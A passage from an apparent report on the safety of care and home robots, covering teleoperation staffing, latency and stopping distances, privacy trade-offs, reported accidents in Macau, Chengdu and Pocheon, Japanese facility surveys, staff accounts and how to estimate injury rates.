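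Owners can also keep NEO out of parts of the home. According to Robots in Life's directory entry *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*, the owner has to approve each connection, and the system can blur people in the video and mask private conversations. These are product descriptions, not test results. An independent tester could ask an operator to try to drive NEO into a blocked bathroom, or check whether the blurring still works when someone is lying under a towel.

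The rule that the owner must approve each connection protects privacy in ordinary use, but it fails when she is unconscious and can't approve anything. A care robot would need an exception that she has agreed to in advance, such as letting a named operator connect if nobody answers a fall alarm within a minute. Consent is also more complicated if the owner is a daughter who lives elsewhere, because she would be approving a stranger's view of her father.

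Other robots besides NEO need operators. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, has also told customers that most tasks will need teleoperation while its robots are in training, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. A commentary in The Robot Report calls homes perhaps the worst possible environment for an early-stage robot, and argues that 1X should openly sell remote labour, including in elder care. That would at least be honest about who is doing the work. But remote labour doesn't reduce the danger of a humanoid falling on someone, and an operator who sees only through the robot's cameras can make new kinds of mistakes.

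*Situated Participatory Design* (2023) used an earlier Stretch robot, steered with a gamepad, to deliver water and pick things up for older residents. The onboard camera wasn't good enough for remote operation, so the researchers added three more. An operator watching the gripper may not notice that the robot's base is about to catch on a resident's walker.

### How many robots one operator can help

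Full teleoperation needs one operator for each working robot, which makes it expensive. Help on request is cheaper because one person can serve several homes. Suppose each robot runs for 40 minutes between interventions, and each intervention takes 5 minutes. While the operator helps one robot, she can in principle leave eight others running, so the most she can serve is

1 + 40/5 = 9 robots

This works only if the robots fail strictly one after another, and even then she has no free time. With five robots, interventions take 25 minutes of every 45, or about 56 per cent of her time.

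In practice, failures can overlap. The table's last two columns are therefore based on running and repair times that vary at random, with many short times and a few long ones, like the recovery times in the hospital simulation.

| Robots per operator | Operator's time needed if no robot waits | Chance that a robot in trouble finds her busy | Average wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 0 min |
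| 3 | 33% | 22% | 1.2 min |
| 5 | 56% | 43% | 3 min |
| 9 | 100% | 76% | 9.4 min |

Average waiting time does not show the delays that matter most. With five robots, about one request in ten waits more than ten minutes, or roughly six requests in a ten-hour day. Such a delay is unimportant when a robot is lost in an empty living room, but if the robot is blocking the bathroom door, the resident may try to climb over it.

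Failures also come in groups. If Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues are right that scheduled interactions work better than ad hoc use, many robots will set off with reminders at breakfast and lunch, and many will get stuck at those times. An internet fault or a bad software update can stop all of them at once. If nine robots stop together and one operator needs 5 minutes for each, the last robot waits 40 minutes for help.

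The calculation also assumes that she can solve every problem from her desk. She can correct a robot's position on the map, as Sobi's supervisors did in Hannover, but she can't pull a rug out of its wheels. A robot that needs help every 45 minutes makes about 13 requests in ten hours. If one in ten requires a visit, somebody has to drive there more than once a day. If only one in 100 does, the household still needs a visit about once a week. A company that wants to serve people who live alone therefore has to count physical visits separately from remote interventions, and needs someone nearby who can visit at night.

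### Delay and lost connections

Distance also makes every reaction slower. Suppose the video takes 0.25 seconds to arrive, the operator takes one second to react, and her command takes another 0.25 seconds to reach the robot. With the braking used in the staircase example, stopping distances compare as follows:

| Speed | Automatic stop, 0.3 s reaction | Remote stop, 1.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
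| 0.3 m/s | 14 cm | 50 cm |
| 0.8 m/s | 56 cm | 1.52 m |

The remote operator is too slow to prevent most collisions in a small flat. The robot's own protective stop has to do that, and it should stay active while she is driving, as should speed limits and keep-out zones. Sometimes she will need to override one of them, for example when the robot has wrongly placed itself inside a wall on its map, but the override should let the robot move only at a crawl and end automatically after a few seconds.

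If the connection fails during teleoperation, the robot needs to detect the failure quickly. Engineers usually have the operator's computer send a short signal several times a second, and the robot stops if the signals cease. A robot moving at 0.3 m/s that waits half a second before reacting travels about 20 cm before stopping. If it waits three seconds, to avoid stopping at every brief interruption, it travels almost 95 cm without anyone in control.

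An autonomous robot that loses its internet connection can finish a short trip under its own limits and return to its dock, but it shouldn't start anything that might need an operator. It also shouldn't depend on the connection returning soon, because a private home may have only one router and nobody who knows the password.

A power cut is worse, because the router goes off while the robot keeps running on its battery. The supervisor then loses contact with the robot in a dark home, when the resident is most likely to fall. A backup mobile connection or a battery for the router would help.

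Companies will also want to use the connection for repairs. The pilot in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) set out to test whether researchers could monitor, maintain and update robots in people's homes remotely. Remote maintenance saves visits, but an operator should watch the robot's first trip after each update.

### Attention and privacy

People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens, so constant watching is less safe than it sounds. If a robot does something dangerous once every 500 hours, a person who watches it for eight hours a day will see this about once every 62 working days. By the second month, she may have stopped paying attention. If she watches four robots on separate screens, a dangerous event will occur about every three weeks, but she will be looking at the wrong screen three times out of four.

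As robots improve, remote supervisors have less to do, which makes it harder for them to stay alert. Unannounced drills can help. The company running the trial could occasionally play a supervisor a recorded fault and time the response, as long as the software never confuses a drill with a real emergency. The response times would also be good evidence to show a buyer.

Staff on the Spanish ward felt reassured by a robot that missed every fall, and families may relax in the same way. A daughter who believes that "someone is watching" may telephone less often. The company should tell her plainly when somebody is looking at the video and when the operator is only waiting for an alarm.

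Remote monitoring also reduces the resident's privacy. A home robot films her in her nightclothes, as well as visitors and paid carers who never agreed to be filmed. Some families in the New Hampshire project were uncomfortable with video monitoring, and the team is exploring alternatives such as wearable devices. However, a remote operator can do less without cameras. A wristband might report a fall, but it can't show whether the robot is pressing against the resident.

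Blurring involves a similar trade-off. To steer the robot around a resident, the operator needs to see where the resident's hands and feet are, but not her face. Replacing the resident with a plain outline would hide her face and still show her position, provided the software detects her. If it doesn't, the operator may see her undressed. Too much blurring could hide a hand on the edge of the table. For most problems, a map with the robot's position and a few laser readings would be enough, and the operator could request video only when the fault isn't clear from the map.

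### What the robot should do while it waits

A stuck robot in a care home can run through its recovery behaviours and then wait for a nurse. In a private home, the wait may last all night, so where the robot stops matters more than how soon it asks for help.

If the robot still knows where it is and its path is clear, it should move to a parking bay, which in a home means a place away from doors, the bed and the route to the toilet. If it doesn't know where it is, it should stay put and lower its arm. It can tell the resident that it has stopped and that she needn't do anything. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend showing a prompt on a large screen when speech fails, which would help a resident who has taken out her hearing aids.

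The installer can prevent the worst cases by forbidding the robot to stop in certain places. In a flat with one 60 cm bathroom door, the simplest rule is that the robot never goes through it. It can stay in the hallway to prompt the resident to wash.

A robot also drains its battery while it waits. Hobbit ran for about eight hours on a full battery, and its developers wanted it to keep at least 30 per cent in reserve, enough to find the user and handle a complete emergency. If it got stuck at ten in the evening with a full battery and kept everything running, it would reach that reserve at about half past three in the morning. A stuck robot should therefore switch off its motors and screen early to save power for the microphone and the emergency call.

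If the operator doesn't answer, the robot needs somebody else to call, perhaps a neighbour or relative with a key, then the emergency services if the resident is on the floor, doesn't respond or can't get out of the room. The time limits should depend on the resident. Ten minutes outside a locked bathroom is a long time for someone with a weak bladder and poor balance, who may hurry when the door opens.

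### Learning from operators, and doing without them

Supervision also produces useful data. Each time an operator frees a robot, the software can record what went wrong, what the operator did and whether it worked. These records cover the situations the robot handles worst, which may be rare in ordinary demonstrations. BGR describes a commercial example, in which NEO collects data in customers' homes so that later versions need less help. Over time, each operator could then supervise more robots.

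The robot can also learn the operator's bad habits. An operator in a hurry may reach across a resident's lap because she can see that he is sitting still. A controller trained on that recording may do the same when he is about to stand up. The company should remove such examples before training and apply the same safety filter to the new version of the controller. The resident also has a stronger claim to refuse the use of video for training than its use in an emergency, because training mainly helps the company and its later customers.

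Remote supervision makes sense for rare, slow problems, such as a robot that can't find its dock or needs permission to enter a bedroom. A person can often tell from one picture that a dark patch is a rug, not a hole. Supervision makes much less sense as a reason to let a robot move fast or use a lot of force near a frail person, because the operator will usually intervene too late.

A manufacturer can test whether its robot depends too much on supervision by cutting the connection without warning. Testers could do this while the robot is passing an older volunteer in a harness, holding a cup over a table or crossing a doorway, and repeat it at night with the lights off. They should then leave the robot alone for twelve hours and check whether a person with a walker can still reach the toilet, the telephone and the front door. The same test covers cases where the company closes or the family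 stops paying for the operator, when the robot should return to its dock and stay there.

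## Accident reports and staff accounts

The trials in care homes and private homes were too short to show how often robots cause rare injuries. Accident reports are written after someone has been hurt, so they can show how it happened. Three accidents that the press reported in 2026 involved robots moving among the public, but none happened in a care home. Staff accounts do come from care settings, but they mostly describe near misses and nuisances.

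### A fright on a pavement in Macau

On 12 March 2026, an elderly woman stopped on a narrow pavement near a housing complex in Macau to look at her phone, and a small two-legged Unitree robot stopped behind her. She was frightened when she noticed it. A widely shared video shows her angrily confronting the robot before two police officers lead it away. She was not physically injured but went to hospital as a precaution, according to The Indian Express (2026), which cited the South China Morning Post.

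The robot belonged to an education centre that used it for promotional events. The person in charge of the centre said it was following programmed instructions under remote supervision and had only waited behind the woman. He thought its lights might have startled her when she turned round. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robot escorted away by police after startling elderly woman in Macau* adds that the operator apologised and that she made no formal complaint. Both newspapers give only the operator's account of what the robot did, and he had an interest in showing that it had worked properly.

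If his account is right, the robot stayed within its limits. It stopped when the woman blocked its path, it didn't touch her, and its operator was nearby, but she still ended up in hospital. This is close to the case that worries Thomessen, and a woman holding a walker might have fallen.

The accident also suggests that waiting is not always a harmless recovery behaviour. Henry and Sobi both began by waiting when they found no path. A delivery robot that catches up with a slow resident in a corridor may also wait, silently, behind someone who can't easily turn round. The manufacturer could make it wait 3 m behind the resident and play a quiet sound well before it arrives. The distance matters more, because the sound won't help a resident who has taken out her hearing aids.

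### A collision in Chengdu and a burn in Pocheon

A humanoid robot performing in Chengdu collided with an older man and bruised him, according to press reports of 4 February 2026. A care home that books such a robot to entertain residents should seat them out of reach of its arms and far enough away that it can't fall on them. Residents in wheelchairs may be unable to move back once the show has started.

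The accident in a South Korean restaurant caused a more serious injury. The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) reports that on 14 November 2026, a serving robot was carrying hot beef-rib soup along a passage in Pocheon when a young boy walking towards it looked back and collided with it. The soup spilled over his arm and caused second-degree burns. Doctors want to see him over the next year to check the burn.

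The Korea Daily doesn't report whether the robot detected the boy or braked, so it isn't clear whether a safety function failed. Better detection might not have been enough anyway. When a robot brakes, the surface of a liquid on its tray tilts. The rise at the front edge of a bowl is roughly

rise = half the bowl's width × braking deceleration ÷ 9.81 m/s²

At the 1 m/s² braking used in the staircase example, soup in a bowl 20 cm wide rises about 1 cm. If the robot brakes at 3 m/s² to stop sooner, the soup rises about 3 cm, and sloshing can roughly double either figure for a moment. A robot that brakes hard enough to avoid a child could therefore still throw soup over him. Driving slowly reduces both the collision and spill risks because the robot can brake gently and still stop in a shorter distance.

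The boy's guardian argued that the restaurant should have used covers or spill guards and put hot dishes lower on the robot. Lids would suit a care home too, but a lower shelf may not, because it could put the soup level with the lap of someone in a wheelchair. The contact limits for force and pressure don't address hot spills, so a robot could pass every test against them and still scald a resident after a light bump.

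The guardian is discussing compensation with the restaurant's insurer and is reportedly also pursuing a criminal complaint. An investigation could reveal the robot's logs, which would show its speed and when it detected the boy. If the parties settle privately, other restaurants and care homes may never learn what went wrong.

### What Japanese care facilities reported

The best figures from care settings come from Japan. The Mitsubishi Research Institute (三菱総合研究所, 2021) surveyed 1,517 facilities known to have introduced care robots and reported the results in *介護ロボットの安全利用に関する調査研究事業 報告書*, a study of how to use the devices safely. In Japan, the term "care robot" includes bed sensors, lifting machines, powered walking aids and toilets as well as talking robots, so the results can't be read as figures for robots that drive themselves.

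Of the 639 facilities that replied, 29 (4.5 per cent) reported at least one accident in the past year that led to a medical examination or treatment, and 89 (13.9 per cent) reported near misses that needed no medical attention.

Accidents were concentrated in a minority of the facilities. Of the 29 facilities, 25 reported how many accidents they had, for a total of 72 (mean 2.88, median 1). At least 13 of the 25 had no more than one accident each, so the other 12 had at least 59 in total. Those 12 may have had more equipment or more dangerous equipment, or they may have kept better records.

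The survey supports the last explanation to some extent. It asked whether facilities had a committee on the safe use of care robots and other digital equipment, and its tables allow a comparison:

| Reported in the past year | 195 facilities with a committee | 444 other facilities |
|---|---|---|
| At least one near miss | 47 (24%) | 42 (9%) |
| At least one accident with medical attention | 13 (7%) | 16 (4%) |

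It is more likely that the committees brought near misses to light, or that facilities with many devices were more inclined to set one up, than that the committees made facilities more dangerous. Only 13 of the 195 facilities gave frequent accidents or near misses as a reason for having a committee, so frequent accidents don't explain most of them. A care home that compares two robots by the number of near misses reported may therefore choose the one whose users pay less attention.

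Only 49 of the 639 facilities passed information about near misses to manufacturers, and only 45 received any from them. If a robot's bumper failed in one home, the next home to buy the same model would probably not hear of it. About 84 per cent of facilities had no manual for accidents or near misses involving the devices, and about 41 per cent did no particular risk assessment before introducing them.

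### Alarms that nobody hears

The Mitsubishi Research Institute's companion guide, *介護ロボットを安全に使うためのポイント集* (2021), describes 27 cases based on the survey and interviews. None of the case titles mentions a robot that drives itself. The editors rewrote the cases as examples and acknowledge that they are few and unevenly spread across device types, so counting them would show little about which type is most dangerous.

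Several cases are nonetheless relevant to mobile robots because they show how supervision fails. In one, a carer kept the phone that received a bed sensor's alerts in a trouser pocket, where the volume button got pressed during other work. The carer missed the alert, and staff found the resident on the floor beside the bed. In another, the alert arrived, but the resident had fallen before anyone reached the room. In a third, a home-care worker switched off a sensor during a visit and forgot to switch it back on.

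A patrol robot that sends its alarms to nurses' phones, as the one on the Spanish ward did, also depends on staff noticing a phone in their pocket. The robot could repeat an alarm until somebody acknowledges it, and send it to a second person after a minute. That would deal with a silent phone, but it wouldn't help if the only carer on duty was lifting someone else, so the time until a person arrives deserves as much attention as the time until the alarm goes out.

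A powered walking aid displayed a low-battery warning, but its user didn't know what it meant and kept using the aid until the motor stopped helping her. A mobile robot shouldn't rely on a resident to understand such a warning, and can instead return to its dock while it still has enough charge.

In the cases with talking robots, residents were handling them. One resident carried a robot off while staff were looking elsewhere, and nobody knew where it was. Another fiddled with a robot and dropped it at her feet. These events were minor, but a geofence doesn't help when someone carries the robot away.

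### A hug that broke a robot

*Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* (Figueroa, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar mishap in Osaka. Researchers gave a small talking robot to an 88-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who lived in an apartment with care staff nearby. The robot was 19.5 cm tall, weighed about 360 g and couldn't move its legs. She liked to hug it, and eventually it fell and broke its neck. She also unplugged the robot's internet router from time to time.

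The researchers fixed the robot to its charging station on a bedside table and hid the router behind the television. The damage didn't recur during the rest of her six months with the robot. They then used the same arrangement with five women who had milder problems and lived alone. Each woman had a robot for 7 to 20 weeks, and the researchers observed no faults in the robots.

Fixing the robot in place kept it from falling but took away some of what users wanted from it. Figueroa and colleagues noticed that people sought physical contact as well as conversation, and one of the five women said she could still hug her robot because it was small and cute.

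The same remedy would not work for a delivery robot, which has to move to be useful. A 360 g toy breaks when a resident pulls it over, but a heavier robot like Lio could injure her. The tipping tests suggested for Lio should therefore check whether a resident could pull it over by hugging it.

### Why ten robots went back in Beijing

Withdrawals are often not a measure of safety. The Beijing elder-care hub, for example, sent back about ten of 43 robots, but the examples of user feedback there that The Straits Times gives concern usefulness. An 80-year-old visitor told the makers of a wearable walking aid that stairs were his main difficulty, and they sped up work on a stair-climbing mode.

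The centre also removed a life-size humanoid modelled on the poet Su Dongpo, which had cost more than 600,000 yuan. It could recite verse and talk about food, but hardly anyone used it after the first try. Its removal is not evidence for or against its safety.

Staff at the centre can watch people use the machines, and at least one supplier keeps a therapist there to help visitors and collect their comments. This makes early changes more likely, which is to the centre's credit. A home where nobody collects feedback might return no robots. A buyer would learn more from why each robot went back and what the manufacturer changed than from the count of ten.

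### Staff who want the robot to stay put

Staff see problems that never become accidents. *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes* (Ren, Wong and colleagues, 2024) draws on four focus groups and 11 interviews, held between June 2022 and July 2023, with 22 staff from a hospital and four care homes in British Columbia. The robot, Double, is a 7.3 kg screen on wheels. Relatives use it to call residents and can drive it remotely.

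In the care homes, the robot stood in a resident's room for two to twelve months, and the family could connect to it at any hour. Once, the robot suddenly moved as a staff member was walking into a room, and she almost stumbled. The family was setting up a call, and she did not know anyone was controlling the robot. A supervisor at the home concluded that it was "better to have it stationary". The supervisor twice described a family driving the robot into the path of staff, though both remarks may refer to the same event.

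At another home, a clinical educator kept the robot in a corner because space was tight and residents used wheelchairs. Colleagues still worried that passing staff or residents would knock it off its dock, especially in shared bedrooms. Families also had trouble driving it back to the dock, so it sometimes had no power for the next call.

A relative in another city can't see who is about to come through the door, so the robot should announce that it is about to move and wait a few seconds first. It could also be blocked from starting while someone is within a metre or so, which would have prevented the near-stumble if its sensors had covered the doorway. Parking it permanently is a cruder limit, but a busy carer can apply it without asking the manufacturer.

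Staff gave Ren and colleagues mostly favourable accounts of the robot. They said it took little of their time and let families visit during the pandemic, including a daughter who was about to give birth and couldn't safely visit her dying father in person. The researchers accept that people with good experiences chose to take part, and that some may have been reluctant to criticise their own workplace. Two of the co-authors had also promoted the robot to colleagues at the homes. Since this group was unlikely to complain, any complaints it did make deserve some weight.

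### One robot on two hospital wards

An older study shows how much the workplace affects such accounts. In 2008, Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi published an ethnography of a hospital delivery robot, based on long observation and interviews. Ohneberg, Stöbich and colleagues summarise its findings in *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* (2023). Staff on the obstetrics ward fitted the robot into their work and described it as helpful and friendly. Staff on the internal medicine ward barely tolerated it, and their hostility went as far as insults and physical attacks.

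The medical ward was noisier and more stressful, with frequent emergencies and patients moving around. Equipment left in the corridors obstructed the robot and led to collisions with staff, patients or visitors. Staff on both wards disliked it when the robot stopped in a corridor for several minutes, because it might be in the way in an emergency. Ohneberg and colleagues don't say how many collisions there were or whether anyone was hurt.

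A safety record from the obstetrics ward would have been a poor guide to the medical ward, even though the machine was the same. The staff's attitude could also distort the record, because people who resent a robot may report every bump and people who have grown fond of it may leave some out. The number of complaints alone would hide this, so a care home should also ask what the robot hit and how fast it was moving.

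These findings are old, and robots now have better sensors, but cluttered corridors still seem to be a problem, judging by the Spanish ward. There is also little long-term experience to draw on. Only seven (16 per cent) of the development stages that Ohneberg and colleagues recorded for nursing robots were practical use. The others were development or testing, when researchers often stay close to the robot and sort out problems that nurses would otherwise have to handle.

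### Approval after an hour and a half

Responses to questionnaires after a short demonstration are much more positive. In *Nurses’ Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care* (Friese, Klebbe and Heimann-Steinert, 2026), 30 people tried the RoMi robot in a simulated ward in Berlin. Twenty-five worked in nursing, and the other five used to. In pairs, they took turns as nurse and patient while the robot passed on messages and delivered small items and drinks. Each session lasted about 90 minutes.

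The median usability score was 20 out of 21, and the median intention to use the robot was 224.5 out of 300, although at least one person scored zero. On a scepticism scale from 4 to 28, the median was 10.5. Because that scale combines perceived risk with worries about disrupted routines and whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, a low score doesn't mean that the nurses judged the robot safe.

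The robot's design gives better grounds for confidence. It is 175 cm tall and weighs 133 kg, but its speed was limited to 1.4 km/h, or about 0.39 m/s. Assuming the reaction time and braking from the staircase example, it would stop in about 19 cm. When it meets an obstacle, it slows down and tries to steer round it, and waits if it can't. It also has an emergency stop button on each side. The study doesn't report measured stopping distances or contact forces, and a 133 kg robot would be hard to push out of a doorway if it broke down.

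In one scenario, the participants playing patients used a walker and a wheelchair. This was a sensible way to check that the robot could hand over a drink in those situations, but a healthy nurse pushing a walker can step aside or recover her balance. The participants had also volunteered after hearing about the study, and the researchers had helped design the robot's tasks. The results support the view that nurses would like this kind of help, but they can't show whether the same nurses would still like the robot after it had blocked a corridor during a night shift.

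Nguyen and Saito (2025), in *Issues in applications of nursing care robots*, asked about disadvantages as well as benefits, but their seven respondents were students on a Japanese care course who had tried devices in an exhibition hall. Some thought people could trip over cords, machines could misunderstand an instruction, and an unstable network was dangerous. The devices listed include a talking robot, transfer aids and a powered walker, none of which travels around a building by itself.

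The students' concerns are reasonable, and two of them match what happened elsewhere. The woman in Osaka unplugged the router, and staff in British Columbia complained that poor Wi-Fi cut off calls. But the students were predicting accidents rather than reporting them. Their seven predictions, made after a visit to an exhibition, are useful for little more than suggesting what to test.

### Where an accident report ends up

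An incident may be reported to several places or to none. In Japan, the Association for Technical Aids (テクノエイド協会) collects voluntary reports on accidents and near misses with care equipment. In principle its register covers events that the product didn't cause, but it also accepts cases with an unknown cause and cases clearly due to poor maintenance or wear. Whether an event belongs in the register therefore depends on a judgement about its cause, which may take months.

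Definitions of an accident also differ. The association counts an event as an accident if someone dies or has an injury or illness that needs a doctor. The Mitsubishi survey separated accidents from near misses by whether the person received medical attention. The woman in Macau was not injured but did go to hospital, so her case would probably count as an accident in the survey and a near miss in the register. This inconsistency is serious for a hazard that harms people by frightening them, because many of them will have no injury for a doctor to examine.

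*福祉用具ヒヤリハット事例集2024* (2025), a casebook from Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省), combines accident information already published by the consumer agency and a product-testing institute with reports from municipalities, home-care providers and others. The editors analyse the reports and rework them into examples. This makes the casebook good for training, but its entries can't be used to count events because they no longer correspond to them one to one.

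The ministry's accident guideline, *介護保険施設等における事故予防及び事故発生時の対応に関するガイドライン* (2025), notes that some facilities do much more than others to prevent accidents and keep them from recurring. A national accident total would reflect these differences as well as the dangers of the equipment.

The US Food and Drug Administration runs a public database of adverse events involving medical devices. A tray-carrying robot is usually not a medical device under US rules, so an injury it caused in a care home would not normally belong in the database.

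Some accidents caused by robots are never reported as robot accidents. At one of the British Columbia homes, one staff member looked after 25 residents at night. If a robot startles a resident and drives on, the carer who later finds her on the floor may record an ordinary fall, and a resident with dementia may be unable to explain what happened. Comparing the time of each fall with the robot's position log would catch some of these cases, if the home keeps the log long enough. Someone who exploits a flaw in a hospital robot's remote access could also cause an accident that looks like a driving error.

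### Why the reports don't give a rate

To calculate an injury rate, a home needs to know the number of injuries and the amount of robot use. Press reports supply neither. Three stories could represent about 30 accidents if newspapers cover one in ten, or about 3,000 if they cover one in a thousand. Coverage also favours odd events with good pictures. A video of police leading a humanoid robot away in Macau was popular, but a newspaper probably won't report that a resident bruised her shin on a delivery robot.

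A trial at least records how long the robot was in use, but it may contain no injuries. Suppose a care home runs a robot for 48 days and nobody gets hurt. If the true rate is r injuries a day and injuries occur independently, the chance of such a clean record is

e^(−48r)

The highest rate still compatible with the record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. That gives

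r = 3.0/48 ≈ 1/16

The home therefore can't rule out a rate of one injury every 16 days. Injuries may be rarer than that, but 48 days without an injury are only weak evidence that they are. The rule of thumb used for the earlier trials, three divided by the number of days, comes from the same calculation.

If staff notice only half of the injuries, the same clean record is consistent with one injury every eight days. Days can also be a misleading unit. The robot in the corner in British Columbia could go months without running into anybody because it hardly moved, and those months are no evidence of how it drives. Hours of driving are a better unit, and encounters with residents would be better still, since a robot can't frighten anyone in an empty corridor.

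A single accident is also weak evidence of the injury rate. If one resident gets hurt during the 48 days, the 95 per cent interval runs from about one injury every nine days to one every five years. The interval alone wouldn't justify taking the robot out of service, but a home might reasonably do so because the details of the injury could reveal a fault that will hurt someone else.

Homes could build much longer records by pooling their data. They would need about 10,950 robot-days without an injury to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that a robot injures fewer than one person in ten years of daily use. Thirty robots could reach that total in a year. Each home would have to use the same definition of an injury, report its driving hours every month, even when nothing happened, and report each software update.
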